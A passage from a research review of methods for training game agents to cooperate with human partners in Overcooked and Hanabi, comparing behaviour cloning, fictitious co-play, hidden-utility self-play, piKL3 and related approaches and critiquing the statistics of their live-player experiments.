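These results leave open how much a good human model could add, because the agents were trained as best responses to poor clones. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that clones trained on the small set of human games stand in one spot most of the time. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the recorded players in three layouts and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play. Both faults also matter for testing, because an agent can look good when paired with a clone that leaves out much of what people do.

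Yang and colleagues tried to make better use of a small number of human games by starting the clone with the parameters of a competent self-play agent, then training it to predict human moves. A clone normally starts with random parameters and must learn from the human data what pots and onions are for. They reasoned that people are closer to perfect play than to random play, so the clone should use the scarce data to learn how people fall short of perfection.

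For an exact standard of comparison, they used a simulated human with settings fitted to real players or chosen by hand. It played one game with itself in each of 40 kitchens, and half of these games served as training data. The clones had to work from the full game state, without hand-chosen features, and cook in five kitchens they had not seen.

The ordinary clone delivered no soups, while the clone that started from self-play delivered them at a rate much closer to the simulated human's. Their prediction errors were almost identical because the ordinary clone kept its error low mostly by predicting that the player would wait. The player waited 55% of the time, so a model that always predicted waiting would be right that often without ever cooking.

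The researchers then trained agents with each clone and tested them with the simulated human. Agents trained with the improved clone scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes only slightly, and kept out of their partner's way. Self-play agents often forced the partner to change course, but they still did better than agents trained with the ordinary clone, so training with a poor human model can give worse results than training without one.

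No live players took part, and the simulated human suited the method. Yang and colleagues remark that in these kitchens, people and self-play agents differed mainly in speed and little in strategy. Where people follow a different convention from self-play agents, a clone that starts from self-play starts with the wrong convention, and a few games may not be enough to correct it in rare situations.

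Other researchers have tried to model differences between people instead of one average player. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, also from 2022, adapts an imitation policy to each new partner. In its Counter Circuit experiment, each live participant played with five adaptive policies, and the policy that had adapted best to recorded partners also scored highest after adapting to people. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) adds an internal signal that steers an imitator towards a style of play. At all four points checked in a Cramped Room game, the description closest to this signal was about rushing onions to the pot, and at all five points checked in Coordination Ring, it was about avoiding congestion. Independent random mistakes can't reproduce a style that lasts through a game, although these checks do not show that the style matched a particular person's.

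A better training method can also improve the results from an existing clone. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) trained agents with the clones that Carroll and colleagues had made for three of the layouts. They added rewards for trying rare actions and for responding to what the human model does, and adjusted the weight of these rewards during training. Their agents scored about 20% higher than those trained with earlier methods. All the tests were simulated. The method also helped in a different game, with a partner that moved in a simplified random way. Hao and colleagues infer from this that the partner's behaviour need not be realistic, but must stay the same between training and testing. Live players' behaviour rarely stays the same, since they learn as they play.

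## Experiments in Overcooked with agents trained without human data

Carroll and colleagues trained each agent with a single clone of human play. An agent could instead practise with many artificial partners that behave differently from one another. If people act like some of these partners, the agent may work well with people even without recorded human games. This approach is the strongest challenge to anchoring agents to human play, because it suggests that varied training partners can replace human data.

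### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues tested this idea with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent in two stages. They first trained 32 agents by ordinary self-play, each from different random parameters, so that the agents could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen. They kept three copies from each run: the untrained network, one that scored about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners at three levels of skill.

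They then froze all the partners and trained a new agent to maximize its average score across the pool, drawing a partner at random for each game. Like the agent of Carroll and colleagues, it is a best response, but to 96 artificial partners instead of one clone.

The partners never learn, so the agent has to adapt to them, and its network can remember what happened earlier in the game. Suppose half the partners always walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, and the team earns a point for each of ten laps in which both cooks walk the same way. An agent without memory would average 5 points, while one that remembers which way its partner walked on the first lap and then copies it would average 9.5.

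Paired with a human proxy, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game when it had trained with both less skilled and finished partners, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished partners alone. Using four different network designs for the finished partners raised the 4.7 to 7.0. With both kinds of partner, the score rose from 8.4 when the partners came from 4 self-play runs to 10.6 when they came from 32, and then levelled off.

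### Fictitious co-play with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with agents in random order, and earned 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out at about 3.4 soups per game. After every two games, players said which of the two partners they preferred.

The agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered significantly more soups with people than the agent trained with a behavioral clone of human players (t = 7.8, p < 0.001). The clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (t = 4.5). Judging by these statistics, training with a clone closed a little over a third of the gap between self-play and fictitious co-play.

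The players also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the clone-trained one, but the evidence for this is much weaker (p = 0.047). The result would not be significant after a standard correction for the four preference comparisons the researchers made. In two kitchens, players sometimes preferred other agents.

The agents' movements help explain the scores. The fictitious co-play agent moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

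The comparison put the human data at a disadvantage. The researchers recorded only five games per kitchen, and used half of this data to build the clone for training and half to build the proxy for testing. The clones played poorly in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. The clone-trained agent also had only one training partner per kitchen, while the fictitious co-play agent had 96. Each self-play run took a billion steps, so fictitious co-play used about 33 billion steps, compared with one billion for the clone-trained agent. The experiment therefore shows that a large, varied pool of partners can beat a single weak clone, but not that artificial partners are generally better than human recordings.

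### What a pool of partners can miss

A pool helps most when a game has few conventions. If each self-play run were equally likely to choose either direction around the ring, the chance that all 32 would miss the direction people use is about one in 4 billion. In the language game of Lerer and Peysakhovich, which has 6,840 equally good codes, a pool of 32 runs would include the right code less than 0.5% of the time. An agent could then succeed only if it learned to work out unfamiliar codes. This may be one reason fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than off-belief learning.

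A pool can also miss behaviour that is common among people but never optimal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions to the pot and made it worthless. More self-play runs would not have solved this, because every run trains for the same reward.

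### Partners with hidden preferences

Yu and colleagues address this problem with hidden-utility self-play, which gives each artificial partner its own reward. The designers first list events that a player might like or dislike, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot. They then draw a random weight for each event, and the partner's hidden reward is

R(hidden) = w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + … + wₘ · φₘ,

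where φₖ records whether event k has happened and wₖ is its weight. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes will cook tomato soup even when onion soup would earn more.

Each partner trains alongside a companion that tries to maximize the ordinary game score, so the partner learns to pursue its preference while another agent is working in the kitchen. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers remove near-duplicates. They start with one partner and repeatedly add the one whose event counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen. Keeping the duplicates made the pool larger but lowered the final agent's scores with human proxies in two of three kitchens.

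The final pool has 36 partners. Half have hidden preferences, and half come from maximum-entropy population training, which adds a bonus for variety among the partners to the ordinary reward. A new agent then learns to earn the highest game score with all of them.

Yu and colleagues prove that for every fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. This guarantee is weak because a reward of zero for everything satisfies it by making every policy equally good. Whether the pool contains human-like partners depends on the events the designers list and the policies that training produces.

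The table compares the method with two others that use no human data. The scores with clones are averages over the agent's two starting positions. The scripted partner only puts tomatoes in the pot.

| Test partner | Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum-entropy population | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 248 | 259 |
| Human clone | Coordination Ring | 161 | 163 | 160 |
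| Human clone | Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 107 |
| Scripted | Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| People | Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 383 |
| People who preferred onions | Distant Tomato | 344 | 325 | 340 |

Hidden preferences made little difference with the clones, which reproduce only a narrow part of human play. They made a very large difference with the tomato script, but the researchers wrote that script to represent the kind of partner their method is designed for.

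The live experiment had 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. Players clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences. When they played for points, that agent did about as well as the others in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and better in Counter Circuit.

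In Counter Circuit, this agent also passed onions over the counter more often than the others, a strategy that training with a poor human clone could easily suppress. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added tomatoes to pots that already held tomatoes an average of 1.4 times per game, while the other agents never did. Learning to help people who like tomatoes did not clearly make it worse with players who preferred onions. The volunteers did not play with any agent trained on human recordings, so the experiment can't show whether human data would have been better.

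*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varies the partners without training more of them. For each round of training, it takes several partners of similar skill and averages their action probabilities with random weights. The agent also has a separate network that estimates a partner's skill from previous games. A possible drawback is that mixing a partner that walks clockwise with one that walks anticlockwise may produce a partner that keeps changing direction, whereas people tend to have consistent habits.

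When paired with a human proxy, PECAN scored higher than five earlier methods in all five kitchens. It also scored higher with 15 human players, but Lou and colleagues tested only PECAN and the maximum-entropy agent with these players. They took the other agents' scores from an earlier paper that used different players, so part of the difference could come from the players.

### One agent, many kitchens

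Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. A program picks one of the five original wall plans, places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It also checks that the cooks can reach everything they need. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five original ones from training.

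An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorize a routine such as "walk three squares right and pick up an onion". The copy of itself that it trains with can rely on this routine, but a person won't know it. When the kitchen keeps changing, such routines stop working, and the agent has to learn what onions and pots are for and how to avoid blocking its partner. Jha and colleagues suggest that these general habits also help with unfamiliar partners.

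The first test used a small game in which two players must go to different target squares. Agents trained on one fixed arrangement often chose the same square as an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained on many arrangements scored 0.93 with separately trained partners, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptive player would get.

In Overcooked, the researchers trained every agent for 3 billion steps. When paired with separately trained copies in the five original kitchens, agents trained across kitchens scored higher than agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T, which uses a partly random partner. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. The new kitchens had the same five wall plans as the training kitchens, so they tested agents only on new arrangements within familiar walls.

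The agents' ranking changed when they played with people, so high scores among separately trained copies did not predict which agent would score highest. Forty people played in Counter Circuit and another 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens significantly outscored fictitious co-play but scored lower than E3T. It had never seen either kitchen, while E3T had trained in both.

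Players nevertheless rated the agent trained across kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way to people even when they are playing badly, which lowers the score. This may also be why players found it easier to work with. A version trained for another 100 million steps in the test kitchen did better there with unfamiliar artificial partners, but worse in new kitchens.

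### Varying both partners and kitchens

Training in many kitchens can't remove every arbitrary convention, because some, such as keeping left or keeping right when players meet, work in any kitchen. Zhang and colleagues, who varied both environments and partners, found a similar problem in a simpler game where two players must go to the same one of two targets. An agent trained by self-play with many target positions coped well with new positions but scored much lower with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, an agent also trained with varied partners scored about twice as much as the first agent.

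Their method resembles fictitious co-play, except that both stages use many kitchens. They train self-play agents across generated kitchens, save copies from early, middle and late in training, and train a new agent with these copies as partners. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. To predict that an onion will appear in a pot, for example, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine varied partners and kitchens without success. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the new agent's scores with unfamiliar partners.

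The combined method had the highest average score when paired with cloned human proxies in the five original kitchens, although its agent had not trained in those kitchens. It also did best with 73 live participants, who each played one game with each of six agents in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. The agent's estimate of a player's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the player reported.

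These results strengthen the case for variety, but the six agents did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study. The combined method also took 21 billion training steps, compared with 3 billion for a single self-play agent trained across kitchens. Its six partners were each trained for 3 billion steps, as was the final agent.

More variety among training partners does not always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool differed in the actions they chose. Their own pool scored 0.30, fictitious co-play's scored 0.31, and the pool from a method called CoMeDi scored 0.43. Yet the agent trained with CoMeDi's pool scored lower with people. Partners can differ in ways that people never do, and practising with such partners may teach an agent little of use.

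### Using human data to steer the variety

Recordings of human play can show which kinds of variety in training partners matter. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that can learn from artificial partners, people or both.

GAMMA first trains a model with two networks. An encoder compresses a player's behaviour in a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. The two networks learn together to maximize

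Σ ln p(aₜ | z, hₜ) − β · KL(q(z | game) || N(0, I)),

where aₜ is the player's action at step t, hₜ is the history before it, and q gives the values of z that the encoder considers plausible for the game. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The KL penalty, weighted by β, keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve, N(0, I). It does not pull the final agent towards human play as an anchor does. Its purpose is to ensure that a value of z drawn at random produces a usable partner.

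To train an agent, GAMMA draws a new z for each game and uses the decoder as the agent's partner. A value of z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner with a style in between. If a few human games are available, the researchers encode them to find their values of z and draw most partners from that region. The model can learn how to cook from the artificial games, so the researchers can use the human games to identify the styles people use.

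In experiments with live players, GAMMA did better than agents trained with three kinds of artificial pools and agents trained with human data. Liang and colleagues also compared the two sources directly and found that human data gave better results, especially in a new, more complex kitchen. They note that this contradicts earlier findings.

One plausible explanation is that the earlier work tested a poor way of using human data. A single clone blends all the recorded players into one average partner, while a generative model can imitate different players in different games. So fictitious co-play's large advantage over a clone may have come partly from training with many partners rather than from avoiding human data.

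### Learning about a partner during play

The agents described so far mostly adapt within a single game, while people get to know a partner over several. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use its memory of recent games with the same partner.

CooT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was trained using 36 partners with hidden preferences, each with a companion trained to work well with it. From records of several games between a partner and its companion, CooT learned to predict what the companion would do next. Its memory is empty when it starts playing with a new partner. After each game, it adds the record to its memory, which holds five games, and uses the stored records to choose its actions, without any change to its parameters.

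CooT averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar artificial partners in five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for hidden-utility self-play. CooT's score was only 57% of what agents trained specifically for those partners achieved. It improved over roughly the first 15 games. When the researchers suddenly switched to a partner with different preferences, CooT recovered within six games.

In the live experiment, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5 points, the maximum-entropy agent 53.0, a behaviour-cloning agent 51.0 and hidden-utility self-play 40.5, though the published margins of error for the top two scores overlap. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. The behaviour-cloning agent had copied the artificial companions, not people, so its score doesn't show what human data could contribute.

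### How free of human data are these methods?

Only some versions of GAMMA trained on recorded human games, but human knowledge also influenced the other agents' training. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents an extra point for each ingredient placed in a pot. Yu and colleagues chose the list of events that a partner might care about, which they acknowledge requires knowledge of the game. The kitchen generator used by Jha and colleagues relies on wall plans that people designed to require cooperation.

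Recorded human play also influenced some design choices. Strouse and colleagues decided which agents to try with people using tests that included a model cloned from human play. Yu and colleagues used such clones to compare ways of building the pool. Choosing a design because it scores best with a clone uses human data, even if the agent never trains with that clone.

This use needs much less data than behaviour cloning, and the resulting method may work in kitchens where nobody has recorded a game. But the designers still need to know what people are trying to achieve. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward does not reflect how people approach the task. GIGAFLOW's driving agents also depended on human judgement, through their carefully chosen rewards.

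### What a fair comparison would need

The table lists the live experiments on agents trained without human recordings. Only the first included an agent trained on such recordings.

| Method | Participants | Kitchens | Agent trained on human recordings | Highest score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 114 | 5 | Yes, with one clone | Fictitious co-play |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 60 | 5 | No | Hidden-utility self-play in harder kitchens, similar scores elsewhere |
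| PECAN | 15 | 5 | No | PECAN |
| Training across kitchens | 80 | 2 | No | E3T |
| Varied partners and kitchens | 73 | 2 | No | Varied partners and kitchens |
| CooT | 36 | 1 | No | CooT |

Methods that weren't tested together can't safely be compared using scores from different papers. Yu and colleagues' reimplementation of fictitious co-play scored about 94 with human clones in Counter Circuit, while the best result in any earlier paper for that kitchen was about 56. When paired with people in Coordination Ring, hidden-utility self-play did about as well as the maximum-entropy agent in its developers' experiment, but 12.5 points worse in the CooT experiment. Training settings, game length and the choice of players can affect scores as much as the method does.

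A fair experiment would give every method the same total number of training steps, including those used to build the partners. All agents would train in the same kitchens, and the same people would then play with each agent in random order. Some test kitchens should be new to every agent, so that training across kitchens is not at a disadvantage in one test and an advantage in another.

The experiment should also separate the effect of the partners' source from the effect of their number. Researchers could train four agents, one each with a single human clone, many human-like partners, a single artificial partner and many artificial partners. If the agent trained with many human-like partners did no better than the one trained with equally many artificial partners, variety would better explain the gains. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues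 did for driving, would show how many recorded games are needed to make collecting human data worthwhile.

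## Experiments with live Hanabi players

The Overcooked clones learned from a handful of games per kitchen, but Hanabi has many more recorded human games. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena to build an agent, piKL3, which they then tested with live players. For comparison, they trained a plain best response to a clone trained on the same games, as Carroll and colleagues had done in Overcooked.

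### How piKL3 works

piKL3 is named after piKL, the anchored search of Jacob and colleagues, and uses a pull towards human-like play at three stages.

It starts by creating stronger and more varied practice partners than a single clone. Hu and colleagues had search programs play each other, with the clone as the anchor, and drew each player's anchor weight at random from values around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A player with a weight near 10 stays close to ordinary human play, while one near 1 can choose strong moves that people often miss. Generating 250,000 games this way took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

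The researchers then trained a new network to imitate these games, giving it the approximate anchor weight as an extra input. Playing with a copy of itself, the network averages 21.81 points when the input is 10 and 22.66 when it is 1. Even the weakest setting scores higher than the original clone (19.72) and the people in the recordings (15.88), so probably none of the practice partners plays like a beginner.

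Next, the agent learns a best response to these partners, with a new setting drawn at random for each game. It picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a), as described earlier, with λ set to 0.1. Suppose people choose a familiar hint 50% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. The agent prefers the odd hint only if it is worth at least

0.1 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.01) = 0.1 × ln 50 ≈ 0.39

more points. The table shows the advantage that a rare action needs over one that people take half the time. The two larger weights are among those used to create the practice partners.

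| How often people take the rare action | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 points | 1.6 points | 16 points |
| 1% | 0.39 points | 3.9 points | 39 points |
| 0.1% | 0.62 points | 6.2 points | 62 points |

At a weight of 10, an action that people take 1% of the time would need an advantage of 39 points to overtake the familiar action, which is impossible because the maximum score is 25. At a weight of 0.1, an action that people take once in a million cases needs an advantage of only 1.3 points. The trained agent can therefore take an unusual action that clearly saves the game, but it mostly ignores unusual actions that offer only a small gain.

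The penalty affects which action the agent picks but doesn't lower its estimate of future points. As a result, small gains that recur through a game never add up to outweigh the penalty. If an unfamiliar hint that people use 1% of the time would earn 0.3 extra points on each of five occasions, the agent rejects it all five times and gives up 1.5 points, though this is a real loss only if a human partner would have understood the hint.

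Finally, piKL3 searches before each move during live play, because a person may lead the game into a situation that never came up in training, where the network's choice could be arbitrarily bad. The search simulates 5,000 continuations, assuming that the partner plays like the human model. Its anchor is the trained agent instead of the clone, with a weight of 2. If the trained agent gives a move one-fiftieth the probability of its most likely move, the search favours the less likely move only if its estimated score is more than 7.8 points higher. Such large differences arise mainly when a move risks the team's last life, because losing it reduces the score to zero.

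### One game each with 56 players

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Board Game Arena's forum, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players had random usernames and could not chat. The agents paused longer when they were less certain of a move, which made it harder to tell them from people.

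The table shows the average scores by the testers' own description of their skill.

| Testers | Number | With human experts | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The difference between the two agents is not significant. Over 56 games, piKL3 scored about 25 points more in total than the plain best response, and 20 of those came from one newcomer's game. The published average and standard error for the two newcomers fit scores of 20 and 0. Without the newcomers, the averages are 17.44 for piKL3 and 17.35 for the plain best response.

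Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts did with the same testers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed the experts. The evidence for this is also fairly weak, because piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if one treats the games as independent. Comparing each tester's three games might give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports only group averages.

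Human experts scored 23.14 with other experts but only 9.12 with beginners. Experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, so they can predict each other, but a beginner doesn't know what their hints mean. In this respect, human experts have the same problem as self-play agents. Hu and colleagues add that many advanced players mostly play with people they know and seldom play the standard two-player game, so the experts had little practice with strangers.

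Expert testers scored almost four points higher with human experts than with piKL3. One likely reason is that the agents learned from games on Board Game Arena, while many experts play elsewhere. The agents also seem to have lost a few games outright and done well in the rest. The expert testers' averages and standard errors are consistent with losing two of 14 games with piKL3 and three with the plain best response, and averaging above 20 in the others. The testers lost no games with human experts.

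### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to have a larger advantage with experts because it had trained with stronger simulated partners and could use search to avoid disasters. They therefore recruited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 | p-value |
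|---|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.21 | 22.23 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

Points are harder to gain near the maximum score of 25. Hu and colleagues note that improving an agent's score from 20 to 21 takes about as much training as reaching 20 from scratch. Perfect games also matter to experienced players, who find them much harder to get than a 23 or 24.

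Neither difference reaches the usual 5% threshold, and the p-values overstate the evidence. The p-values match the published standard errors only if they come from one-sided tests, which can detect that piKL3 is better but not that it is worse. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.19 for the score and 0.12 for perfect games. These calculations also treat all 224 games as independent, although as few as 12 experts may have played them.

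Alternating the agents was a good design because each expert's skill and growing experience affected both agents about equally, but there were too few games. Scores varied by about six points from game to game, so an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point would require roughly 540 games per agent, almost five times as many as Hu and colleagues collected.

### How far the simulated scores were off

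The plain best response averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with. Its scores with people were 2.0 to 6.5 points lower:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The clone | 23.19 |
| Experts in repeated games | 21.21 |
| Expert testers, one game each | 16.93 |
| All testers, one game each | 16.73 |

Some of the gap for the full group of testers comes from the beginners in it, with whom human experts also scored badly, rather than from errors in the clone. The expert testers provide a cleaner comparison. They averaged 23.14 with human experts, which shows that they could play at the level of the simulated score, but 6.2 points less with the plain best response.

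In the repeated games, experts came within two points of the simulated score. They may have learned the agent's habits, as players in Overcooked learned to step aside. But they were also paid by the point and may have been more skilled than the expert testers. The two experiments aren't enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the plain best response had learned to exploit flaws in the clone, because it scored 23.19 with the clone, which averages only 19.72 when paired with itself. But a strong agent could also raise the score by giving clearer hints and making fewer mistakes. Testing the agent with a second clone trained on different games, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked, would help distinguish these explanations.

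The best response that scored 22.59 with the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues may also score lower with real people, though the drop could be larger or smaller.

The two agents' scores also differed little in simulation. Without the final search, piKL3's trained agent scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with its own practice partners, about the same as the plain best response scored with the clone. Neither agent played with the other's simulated partner, so these scores don't show which would play better with an unfamiliar partner.

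### What the missing comparisons leave unknown

piKL3 differs from the plain best response in three ways: it has better practice partners, a penalty during training and a search during play. Hu and colleagues couldn't afford enough live games to test these separately. If piKL3 really is better with experts, any one of the three could be responsible.

The best way to build the next agent depends on which change produced the gain. If the search produced all of it, adding search to the plain best response would work as well, and the penalty on unusual moves would be unnecessary. If the practice partners produced it, researchers should focus on modelling strong players. If the penalty produced it, that would be direct evidence that a best response needs to stay close to human play. Including or omitting each of the three changes gives eight possible agents, and the experiments tested only two.

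The live experiments also left out agents trained without human data. Hu and colleagues considered the comparison unfair because such agents scored about 16 with a similar clone, while piKL3 and the plain best response scored about 23. A live comparison would have been more informative, because scores with a clone had just proved a poor predictor of scores with people, and agents that trained with a clone have an advantage when tested with one.

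The paper doesn't report piKL3's score when it plays with a copy of itself or count its unusual strategies, so it is unknown how much learning from human data reduced its strength or novelty. Comparing piKL3 with the plain best response doesn't show the loss of strength, because the best-response agent also learned from human data.

### Other-Play with people

In 2020, Hu and colleagues had 20 board game club members play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, did badly with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent had easier cards.

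| | Self-play agent | Other-Play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 9.15 | 15.75 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 85% | 45% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the agents were equally good, a result this favourable to Other-Play would occur in about 4 of 1,000 such experiments. This is good evidence that removing some arbitrary conventions helps an agent play with people, even without recordings of human play.

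Other-Play training did not make the agent a reliable partner for people. It scored over six points less with them than the 22.07 that Other-Play agents averaged with separately trained partners. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours in training doesn't prevent this convention, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour is named.

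The Other-Play agent's score of 15.75 and piKL3's 17.18 aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differed. The 2020 experiment let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, while the 2022 experiments gave them 0. Only 11 of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent ended with a life left, so even with perfect scores in all 11, its average under the stricter rule would have been 13.75. The players also differed, so this calculation doesn't establish which agent is better.

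### Hand-written programs and human hints

Agents that follow hand-written rules have done about as well with people as Other-Play has. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports a best average of 15 points for a rule-based agent with human partners, and 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live. The players Dizdarević and colleagues studied averaged 23.09 on the same site, but they all used the H-Group conventions. Whether an agent plays as well with people as people do with each other therefore depends heavily on the people in the comparison.

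One way to play well with people is to infer why they gave a hint. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that people played with three programs, one of which, called Full, treats hints as signs of what the partner intends. Full played 5,965 cards. The literal content of the hints and the visible cards implied that 32.3% of these plays would fail, but only 15.4% did. The other two programs almost never played a card unless it was certain to fit.

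Full's partners therefore gave it useful information beyond the literal content of their hints. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a few people contributed many of the plays. Weighting participants equally shrinks the gap between expected and actual failures from 16.9 to 10.1 percentage points. The analysis also can't show that interpreting intentions caused the gap, since it includes no version of Full with only that part removed.

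### When players dislike an agent that scores well

People may not want to play again with an agent that scores well. In 2021, 29 adults each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a rule-based program that averages 23.0 points with a copy of itself. Nobody told them which agent was which, and the order varied between players. The players also answered surveys about how well they understood each partner, how much they trusted it and how much they enjoyed playing with it.

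The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but with so few players and such variable scores, this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. Players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Any difference in score was small compared with this difference in opinion.

Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more points with Other-Play. One player scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and another scored 57 and 28. Both expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, as did the only other player to score 24 in a game with Other-Play.

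Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts are used to recognizing familiar situations and knowing what a hint should mean, so much of their knowledge is useless with an unpredictable partner. Many also agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, which they could not do with the agent.

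The players' comments show why a single survey question can mislead. Some players reported a low mental workload with Other-Play, but several of them had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. One complained that when given information, the agent "just throws it away".

A larger experiment found a similar preference for a rule-based program over a different learning agent. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games with each of three partners: another person; Piers, a rule-based program derived from human play; and a Rainbow agent trained by reinforcement learning with Piers as its partner. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, using statements about, for example, whether the partner made its goals clear.

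| Partner | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 |
| Piers, the rule-based program | 3.7 |
| Rainbow, trained with Piers | 2.4 |

The students didn't know during the games whether their partner was human, but they found out before giving their ratings. Knowing might have affected the small difference between the person and Piers, but it is less likely to explain the much larger difference between the two programs.

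Rainbow's low rating suggests a problem with best responses in general. Rainbow had trained with a partner whose strategies came from people, yet people found it much less cooperative than that partner. A best response need not act like its partner, so people may find it hard to follow. However, Rainbow had trained with a single fixed program, so it had less practice with varied play than an agent trained with piKL3's range of human models. The experiment also can't show how much of the dislike came from unfamiliar conventions rather than mistakes.

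*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 241 players on what makes people like an agent. The researchers also compared the players' opinions with properties of the agents that can be measured without human partners. A team's score in the game only weakly predicted how much players liked the agent, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.35, which account for about 4% to 12% of the variation in ratings.

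Agents trained with off-belief learning were among the highest rated, while those trained with Other-Play again received low ratings. An agent can therefore be a well-liked partner without training on human data, but reducing arbitrary conventions is not enough by itself.

Siu and colleagues could not include piKL3, because its developers had trained it on purchased human games and never released it. A live comparison between piKL3 and off-belief learning would show whether the extra human data improves the score, the players' opinion of their partner, or both.
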